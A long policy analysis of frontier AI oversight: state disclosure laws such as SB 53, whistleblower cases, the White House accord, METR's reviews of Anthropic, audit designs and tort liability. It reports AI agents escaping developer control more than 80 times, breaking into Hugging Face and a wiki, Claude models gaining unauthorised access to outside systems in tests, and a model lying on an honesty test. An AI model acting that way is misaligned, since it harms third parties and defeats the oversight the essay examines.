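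These people need different kinds of information. The hospital needs results that it can compare between companies, and the attorney general needs promises specific enough to tell whether a company has broken them. Legislators need to hear about near misses as well as disasters. California's SB 53, the only one of the three state frontier AI laws already in force, meets some of these needs better than others.

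### What California's law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, which are companies that pass both its computing and $500 million revenue thresholds.

A large developer must publish a *frontier AI framework* describing how it handles ten matters. These include how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them, but the developer must follow whatever it has written. It could probably satisfy the item on outside assessors by writing that it consults them when it sees fit.

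With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, including their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, though statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. This rule also covers statements outside the framework, including those in interviews and voluntary policies.

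Some information goes only to the state. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. It does this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Developers must also report a *critical safety incident* to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

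The public cannot obtain these reports through the state's public records law. From January 2027 the Office must give the legislature and the governor an annual summary that leaves out the companies' names. Until then, the law does not give the public even a count of the incidents companies have reported.

Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties, by suing for up to $1 million per violation. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned that much revenue about every eight minutes. Bad publicity, or having to explain a false statement to investors, is probably a stronger deterrent.

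### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The two laws now require the same frameworks and transparency reports, and define catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

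New York and California differ mainly in who runs the system. New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write binding rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's legislators refused to let their Attorney General change even the definition of a covered developer.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Its duties to report to the state and protect whistleblowers begin on 1 January 2027, but large developers need not publish frameworks or undergo audits until a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The act is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier models, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports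 that only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Alleged breaches

The first accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' safety promises, alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards its own Preparedness Framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do, but it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026).

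The Midas Project made a stronger case in September by alleging at least three breaches during the year. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the law, sorts models into risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had promised to give each new model a tier from one to three in every category, but published none for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. It assessed them under the older Preparedness Framework instead. OpenAI's own agents had just shown the danger of loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess.

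OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, but that would be a weak defence, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their results. The accusation also shows how disclosure can help outsiders, since a small non-profit with no power to demand documents found the discrepancy by comparing what OpenAI had promised with what it published. But the non-profit couldn't sue OpenAI under SB 53, because only the Attorney General can.

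California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. On its title page, his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The state is thus using OpenAI's public assurances as evidence against it, although no court has yet decided whether they were false.

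The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta alleges that the company otherwise answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The public learned the number of incidents from the lawsuit, not from any document that SB 53 required OpenAI to publish.

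### Why the Hugging Face break-in did not count

California officials said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is surprising, because the complaint describes hundreds of agents attacking another company for about two and a half days, but it follows from the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

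Losing control of a model, or having its weights stolen or altered by an outsider, counts only if someone is hurt or dies. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law reserves that term for events on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count even if nobody is injured, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

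An aviation regulator that heard only about fatal crashes would learn little about how to prevent them. But a rule that covered every loss of control would have produced more than 80 reports from OpenAI alone, and many might have been trivial. Legislators could instead require a report whenever a model breaks into someone else's computer, which would have covered the Hugging Face incident without overwhelming the Office with reports.

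State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, first proposed a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Wiener now says Newsom should have signed it. OpenAI opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the company wanted the rules to go beyond reporting. Publicity about the break-in therefore changed the debate, though SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report it.

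Companies are not always so forthcoming. According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, but disclosed the incident only after independent researchers revealed it. The company has conceded that it needs clearer standards for when to disclose incidents.

### Protecting insiders

Employees can often spot omissions in a safety report that outside readers usually miss. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes what they risk by speaking up. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote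 in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them. Those laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and the dangers the letter's signatories feared were not yet illegal.

SB 53 partly fixes this. A developer may not punish a *covered employee* for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who used it every month, and report to directors every quarter.

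SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee who sues need only show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This matters because companies rarely admit to retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. But her concerns were about child safety, and SB 53's special protection covers only catastrophic risks and breaches of the law itself.

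The AI law's whistleblower protection also covers relatively few people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. A covered employee must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains a model and notices something alarming may not qualify. They could still report a violation under California's general whistleblower law, but that is little help if the danger breaks no law.

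### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as insisting that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A thief or a foreign intelligence service could use such details, so the company had a legitimate reason to protect them.

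The researchers give a different account. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working across companies to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers' joint letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the three lost their jobs "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". The researchers also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly.

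Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers might have broken a confidentiality rule while doing what they thought their safety work required. An outsider would need to know what the researchers shared and whether a manager had approved it to judge that, but OpenAI gave no such details when it defended the dismissals.

The law probably would not protect them in any case. Charlie Bullock, who had no firm opinion on the dismissals, explained that California protects employees who go to the government or raise concerns inside the company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. He thinks this limit is probably right. An outside group has no public mandate, and a company cannot easily control what happens to its secrets once they are shared. But evaluators such as METR are among the few outsiders able to understand a technical warning. A narrower change would protect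 employees who answer questions from an evaluator that the company itself has invited in.

Representative Greg Casar wrote that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers". Later in October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Even if OpenAI's account is correct, its remaining staff can't check it, and some may decide to stay quiet. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by requiring a judge who is considering a temporary order for a dismissed whistleblower to take into account the effect on other covered employees.

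### Promises vague enough to keep

A law that makes companies keep their safety promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, based on the Midas Project's monitoring, finds the framework much less detailed than the policy. The framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding precautions to them. The detailed commitments remain in the voluntary policy, which Anthropic can rewrite.

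SB 53 bans misleading statements, so Anthropic cannot legally claim to follow its voluntary policy while knowingly ignoring it. But the ban does not stop a company from openly weakening such a policy, because that is not misleading.

Gallagher reports that Dean Ball sees an advantage in SB 53's lack of detailed requirements, because he thinks AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Ball has a point about technical standards, but legislators could let companies choose their own thresholds and still require every framework to state what the company will do when a model crosses one.

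Precise promises make breaches easier to find. In August 2025, before SB 53, Elon Musk's company xAI pledged not to release any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models. Google promised new risk evaluations whenever an update materially improved a model's performance. In February 2026 it released an update that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, and at first cited the older model's evaluations. It later said additional tests had confirmed the update was safe.

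These examples come from a group that campaigns for stricter oversight, and they show companies breaching or evading voluntary policies, not SB 53. Broader evidence is scarce. Gallagher cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 but that outside assessments of their compliance were still limited.

SB 53 lets companies redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. Investigators can demand the original later, but the law does not require companies to send it to a regulator routinely, so a company that hides too much may never be challenged.

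Even a full report may be hard to use. OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex that it was activating the safeguards associated with its "High" rating, but according to Gallagher, readers had to reach page 29 to learn that these measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Companies also measure risk differently. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on OpenAI's federal blueprint, points out that comparable transparency reports would depend on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. A hospital choosing between two models may therefore have two long reports and no sound way to compare the models' risks. People who are affected by a model but aren't customers can't respond to a report by cancelling a purchase, however well they understand it.

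### How much power the state gains

People who fear a powerful new regulator have less reason to fear disclosure laws, because an agency that only receives reports has few ways to threaten a company. California has divided even these modest powers among several bodies. The Office of Emergency Services can review incident reports and pass them on, but it cannot fine a developer or delay a model. The California Department of Technology can only make recommendations. The Attorney General has to persuade a court, and can win at most $1 million per violation. By comparison, Anthropic estimated that the Pentagon's measures against it would cost billions.

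Confidential reports give officials knowledge that the public lacks. The Office and the Attorney General may share them with the governor, the legislature or the federal government. An official who wanted to help a company could ignore an alarming report, and outsiders might never find out. An Attorney General could also pursue one developer and overlook the same breach by another, and nobody else could enforce the law against the second. Publishing more of the reports would reduce officials' advantage over the public, though some details would help attackers.

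The reply also has a drawback, because an agency without enough power to bully a company usually can't stop a dangerous release either. When Bonta asked a court to order changes at OpenAI, his complaint relied on powers that California had before SB 53.

New York's new office will have more authority of its own, including the power to write rules. Its rules could specify what a useful safety report contains, which would address much of the vagueness in California's system. They could also add burdens that legislators never considered.

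## Outside audits: who chooses, pays and hears the auditor

A disclosure law lets outsiders read a company's account of its own safety, but it gives them few ways to check whether that account is true. An external auditor can examine the evidence behind the company's claims.

An outside auditor starts from a company's claims. If the company says its staff would notice a model trying to evade oversight, the auditor could read the monitoring records, interview the staff, and stage a few evasions to see whether anyone reacts. By contrast, when Anthropic tests whether Claude could help someone build a weapon, its own staff choose the test and interpret the result. When officials at CAISI test a model, they measure what it can do, but they may learn little about how the company trains and monitors it.

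### What makes an audit a check

Suppose an audit finds that an AI company's monitoring misses half of the staged attempts to evade it. An auditing firm that hopes to keep the company's business has a reason to describe this gently. The firm may also know only part of the problem if the company kept its most capable unreleased model out of the audit. Managers can ignore the report if only they receive it, but directors, a regulator or the public could press them to act. Even then, managers may do nothing unless the company could lose something, such as a certificate, its insurance or its legal permission to sell the model.

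Even an audit with no penalty can be useful, because companies find problems while preparing for it. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 test records, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while gathering records to share with the evaluator METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. They then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

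### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment. A committee of independent directors hears from all of them and ensures the company fixes any problems.

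The accord creates no legal duties, though its text leaves room for later laws. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House published some on 3 December, after its AI task force met the companies. Each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls must be in place by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have a committee of independent directors review compliance by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

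Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could sign a contract on 30 December and keep its promise even if the auditor never completed a report. It faces no penalty if it misses the deadline altogether. Oddly, the companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Those standards are internal, so an auditor may only confirm that a company meets a standard it wrote for itself in January. The directors may also meet to review compliance before they receive an audit.

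Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design its safety controls, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Customers might then mistake a limited finding for a general endorsement. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from strict rules about who may do them, but she is right that two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality.

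The accord may still have some effect. Six companies have publicly promised to hire auditors, so journalists and legislators can ask in January whether they did. A large developer that falsely claimed to have passed an audit of catastrophic risks might also break SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit, has reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times in 2026. For a review in March, METR (2026) received a report on possible sabotage by Claude, including five passages missing from the public version.

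In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions badly framed, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests and other evidence suggested that the model could not yet do such research.

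Anthropic published its next *Risk Report* in August. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the 186-page report raises the estimated risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". *Misalignment* means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic also disclosed that it had taken eleven months to notice a gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse.

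In discussing misalignment in its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that the misbehaviour it knew about was unlikely to do much harm, and that a severe flaw running through all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have escaped notice. It added that its safeguards would probably limit the damage from most kinds of misalignment. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but this is not an outside opinion because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

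Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's verdict on 20 October. They had seen only Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic had trained or guarded them well. They thought the report was far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk had there been one.

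An auditor's agreement that risk is low offers limited reassurance if the model is safe mainly because it lacks ability. The next, more capable model may not be safe, and the review came out three months after the date it assessed. Companies can also quote the auditor's agreement and leave out the criticism of their evidence.

Examples in the internal report that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could tell readers this but could not show them the examples. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut parts of it, so METR could publish its criticism only with the company's permission. Anthropic did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after hearing its comments.

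Anthropic had meanwhile begun giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators would instead see this material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

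METR published two more reports on 5 November, after seeing much more of Anthropic's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider with access to the evidence had publicly questioned a decision that companies usually make alone, but METR could not make Anthropic change it.

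The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

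So the public got less of the evidence when METR had more access. In October METR saw one document and published its review without cuts. In November it saw far more, but readers had to take much of its reasoning on trust. Trusting METR is still better than trusting the company under review, if METR is independent.

### How independent is METR?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR is not independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

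Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison makes Anthropic's arrangement look better than it is, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors if it dislikes their findings. But Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight, since METR publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence in its May and October reviews despite its friendships. Those reviews cannot show how METR would behave if Anthropic threatened to end its access.

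Some closeness between auditors and companies may be hard to avoid while so few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them. Many of these people have worked at the companies or know someone who does. A law could still require evaluators to disclose such ties and stop companies from dismissing evaluators over unwelcome findings. It would also need to protect employees who, like Tomek Korbak at OpenAI, talk to evaluators.

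### Accountants and rating agencies

Financial auditors have faced similar conflicts of interest for decades because the companies they audit also pay them. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work, so Andersen could have lost much more than the audit fee if it upset Enron's managers.

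Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. Accounting firms may no longer sell most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. Independent directors, not managers, hire the auditor, and the partner in charge must change every five years. The act also created a public board that inspects accounting firms and can punish them. The White House accord gives independent directors a similar role in receiving reports, but it does not ban consulting, require rotation, or provide for anyone to inspect the auditors.

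Rating agencies had a worse record. Banks that sold mortgage bonds before the 2008 financial crisis paid agencies to rate them, and could take their business elsewhere if they expected a poor grade. The federal Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Congress considered having a public board assign agencies to certain bonds, so that banks could not shop for a lenient one, but left the decision to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which studied the idea and did not adopt it. Agencies now face yearly inspections, but bond sellers still generally pay them.

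An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that assigning auditors at random can work. Factories there had been hiring and paying the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal standard, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The researchers introduced the changes together, so it is unclear which mattered most.

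### Four ways to organise an audit

Most proposals for AI audits keep some role for private auditors but change whom they answer to. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license them. Dean Ball has proposed protecting developers from some lawsuits if they submit to private certification. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. The last row of the table shows how such a body would work if it closely followed FINRA.

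| Design | Who appoints and pays | What the auditor may see | Who gets the report | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit chosen by the company, as in the White House accord | The company | Whatever the company agrees to show | A committee of the company's board | Directors tell managers to fix the problem |
| Evaluators whom the government licenses and inspects | The government decides who qualifies; the law must settle who selects and pays | Whatever the law makes the company show | A government agency | The agency can act, for example by suspending the model |
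| Private certification in return for legal protection | The developer picks from licensed certifiers, which compete partly on cost | Whatever the certifier requires | The certifier, whose work a public commission reviews | The developer can lose its protection from lawsuits |
| Industry body modelled on FINRA | The body examines its own members, whose fees fund it | Any relevant records it demands | The industry body, under a government agency | Fines, suspension or expulsion |

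Government licences would keep out unqualified evaluators, and an evaluator that ignored a serious danger could lose its licence. But if developers can pick any licensed evaluator, they still have a reason to pick the most lenient one. Assigning evaluators, as in Gujarat, would remove that choice. It would also give more influence to whoever makes the assignments, and an official who could stop a release after an unfavourable audit would have even more power.

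Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that private bodies do most of the work instead of officials. A public commission would license several of these bodies, each with its own technical standards, and developers could choose whether to join one. Each body would audit its developers once a year, and certified developers would be immune from tort suits over harm caused by other people's misuse of their models. The immunity would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct. It also would not cover harm from a developer's own use of a model, so Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI over the break-in during internal tests.

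Ball expects competition between certifiers to produce better methods at lower cost, but it could also lead developers to seek out the laxest certifier. To discourage this, he proposes that if the commission revokes a certifier's licence for negligence, every developer it certified loses its immunity. Developers would then have a reason to avoid lax certifiers, because a disaster at one company could expose the certifier's other clients to lawsuits.

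This is a clever incentive, but the commission might be reluctant to use it. There are only a few frontier developers, so revoking one certifier's licence could remove protection from much of the industry at once. Ball calls the power a "blunt instrument" and wants the commission to reserve it for serious misconduct, so a certifier that was only slightly too lenient might never lose its licence.

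Ball would also limit the commission's powers so that its work is less likely to spread beyond its original purpose, a problem known as *mission creep*. The commission could license, investigate and remove certifiers, but would have no broad authority to write rules. To keep certifiers independent, legislators could require certifiers' staff to sell their shares in AI companies, bar people who recently worked in the industry from certifiers' boards, or cap the proportion of certifiers' staff who recently worked in it.

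For catastrophic risk, the main difficulty is the immunity. If a certified developer's model helped a terrorist spread a disease, the victims might have no claim against the developer unless they could prove something like gross negligence. Ball suggests addressing this by limiting full protection to harm below a certain level, such as $500 million of property damage. Above that level, the developer might have no protection, or courts might presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the victims proved otherwise.

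A FINRA-style body could make membership compulsory. American firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join FINRA, which writes rules, demands records and can expel members, and the SEC has to approve most of its rules. This gives FINRA both industry expertise and real penalties. However, FINRA oversees thousands of firms, so it can usually offend one of them without much risk. A body for frontier AI might have half a dozen large members, any of which could pay a substantial share of its budget. Its examiners would also see members' secrets, so members might resist sharing much with a body that their rivals help to run.

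### What auditors can verify

Accountants can compare a company's books with its bank statements, and a second inspector can repeat a measurement at a factory chimney. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that no comparable check yet exists for the risk that people will lose control of AI. Good results on existing tests may show only that training taught the model to pass them. Companies also rarely make structured, standard claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute.

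Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence itself, so that many researchers can argue over it and develop standards. This would help most where the evidence is ambiguous, and METR found that much of the redacted material in its November assessment was ambiguous. But publishing everything could also help attackers and rival developers.

Auditors could begin with narrower factual questions, such as whether a company ran the tests it had promised, whether a supposedly isolated model was connected to the internet, and how many times staff lost control of an agent. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records, for example, could have counted the more than 80 times the company lost control of agents without first deciding how dangerous those agents were.

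## Liability: courts and juries as a decentralised check

A court can make an AI company pay for the damage done by agents it lost control of, whereas an auditor can count these incidents but cannot order payment. *Tort law* lets people sue over most civil wrongs other than broken contracts, from car crashes to medical mistakes. It applies to AI companies without any new statute, because everyone has a duty not to injure other people carelessly. American judges have developed most of this law case by case, and each state has its own version.

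### Negligence, defective products and dangerous activities

Most claims against an AI developer would be for *negligence*, a failure to take reasonable care. The plaintiff must show that the developer owed them a duty of care and broke it, and that the breach caused an injury the law compensates. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), courts look at expert opinion and at what other companies do when judging whether a developer took reasonable care, and they often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence.

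A developer owes this duty to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, so a hospital patient who has never used ChatGPT could sue OpenAI. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues considered a case in which researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes from the test system and damages millions of machines. They thought the company could be liable under existing law. Two years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests.

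*Product liability* covers injuries from defective products. Much of it resembles negligence, though lawyers often call it strict liability, and the rules vary by state. It is also unclear whether an AI model counts as a product. Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would settle this by defining frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It would also allow *joint and several liability*, which lets a victim collect full damages from any one of the responsible companies. But Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that product liability generally does not cover models that a company uses only internally, so it would have been little help to Hugging Face.

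Under *strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities*, a company must pay for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. The law professor Gabriel Weil gives two examples in *Your AI Breaks It?*, a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off someone's hand and a firm whose dynamite throws rubble at a passer-by. To decide whether an activity qualifies, judges consider how large the risk is, whether care could remove it, and how useful and unusual the activity is. Training a frontier model might qualify, because few companies do it and the dangers may be very great. However, courts rarely recognise new activities as abnormally dangerous, and they usually refuse to apply the rule to the seller of a dangerous object that someone else misused.

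Suppose an AI agent managing a warehouse switches off the cooling system and starts a fire that spreads to the house next door. To win a negligence claim, the neighbour must show that the developer should have tested or restricted the agent more carefully. In product liability, the neighbour must usually show that the agent was defective. Under strict liability, the neighbour need only show that the agent caused the fire.

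Some victims would struggle to win compensation under any of these rules. Negligence law mostly protects people's bodies and property, and covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer. The customer may have no negligence claim, although a human salesperson who did the same would have committed a crime. Ramakrishnan wants courts to require developers to take reasonable care not to release agents whose behaviour would be criminal or seriously wrongful in a person.

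### Who can bring a case

Only California's Attorney General can enforce SB 53, but anyone with a legally recognised injury can bring a tort claim, which is the main reason for calling tort law decentralised. Thousands of judges and juries in fifty states may hear such claims, and no official can tell them all to stop. A company that wins over one judge must still persuade the judges in other cases. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this makes the courts harder for an industry to capture than a single agency, but they concede that rich companies can influence the law in several states at once. Business groups have long lobbied legislatures to limit tort claims.

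Lawsuits also uncover information that companies prefer to keep private, because each side can demand documents and question witnesses before trial. Ramakrishnan cites evidence that private lawsuits have helped start car recalls, and that companies may fear damage to their reputation more than the money they could lose. Lawsuits can therefore complement disclosure laws, under which companies write their own safety reports, by letting the other side's lawyers choose many of the questions.

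Customers may have weaker claims than bystanders. People who use software must usually accept terms that limit what they can recover if it fails. As Dean Ball explains in *How Should AI Liability Work*, courts rejected similar disclaimers for physical products in the twentieth century but still accept them for software. Bystanders have accepted no such terms, so tort law lets some people challenge AI companies even if they have no influence as customers, investors or employees.

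### Juries

If a tort case goes to trial, a jury of ordinary citizens usually decides whether the company was careless and how much it should pay. The judge decides legal questions, such as whether the company owed the plaintiff a duty. Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century French writer on American democracy, considered the jury a political institution as well as a legal one because it gives citizens a share in governing.

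Like the members of Aytac's citizen boards, jurors are chosen largely at random to decide a single matter. Their role then ends, so a company has little reason to offer them jobs. Even jurors who don't understand how a model works can judge whether managers who had heard about a danger should have delayed a launch.

But a jury represents only the district it comes from. Twelve Californians might decide whether a model used in Brazil was reasonably safe, and Brazilians would have no say. Jurors also rarely give reasons for their verdict, which makes it hard to meet Pettit's requirement that people be able to examine and challenge the reasons behind a decision. And a verdict for damages does not oblige the company to change its conduct, so a company that earns more from a risky product than it loses in court can keep selling it and pay the damages.

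Most cases never reach a jury. A judge may dismiss a claim because the company owed the plaintiff no duty, but far more often the two sides settle. A settlement may be best for a grieving family, but it leaves the public without a verdict, and the company can pay to end a case before damaging evidence comes out at trial. When a jury does decide a case, the judge can overturn a verdict that no reasonable jury could have reached.

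### The lawsuits against OpenAI

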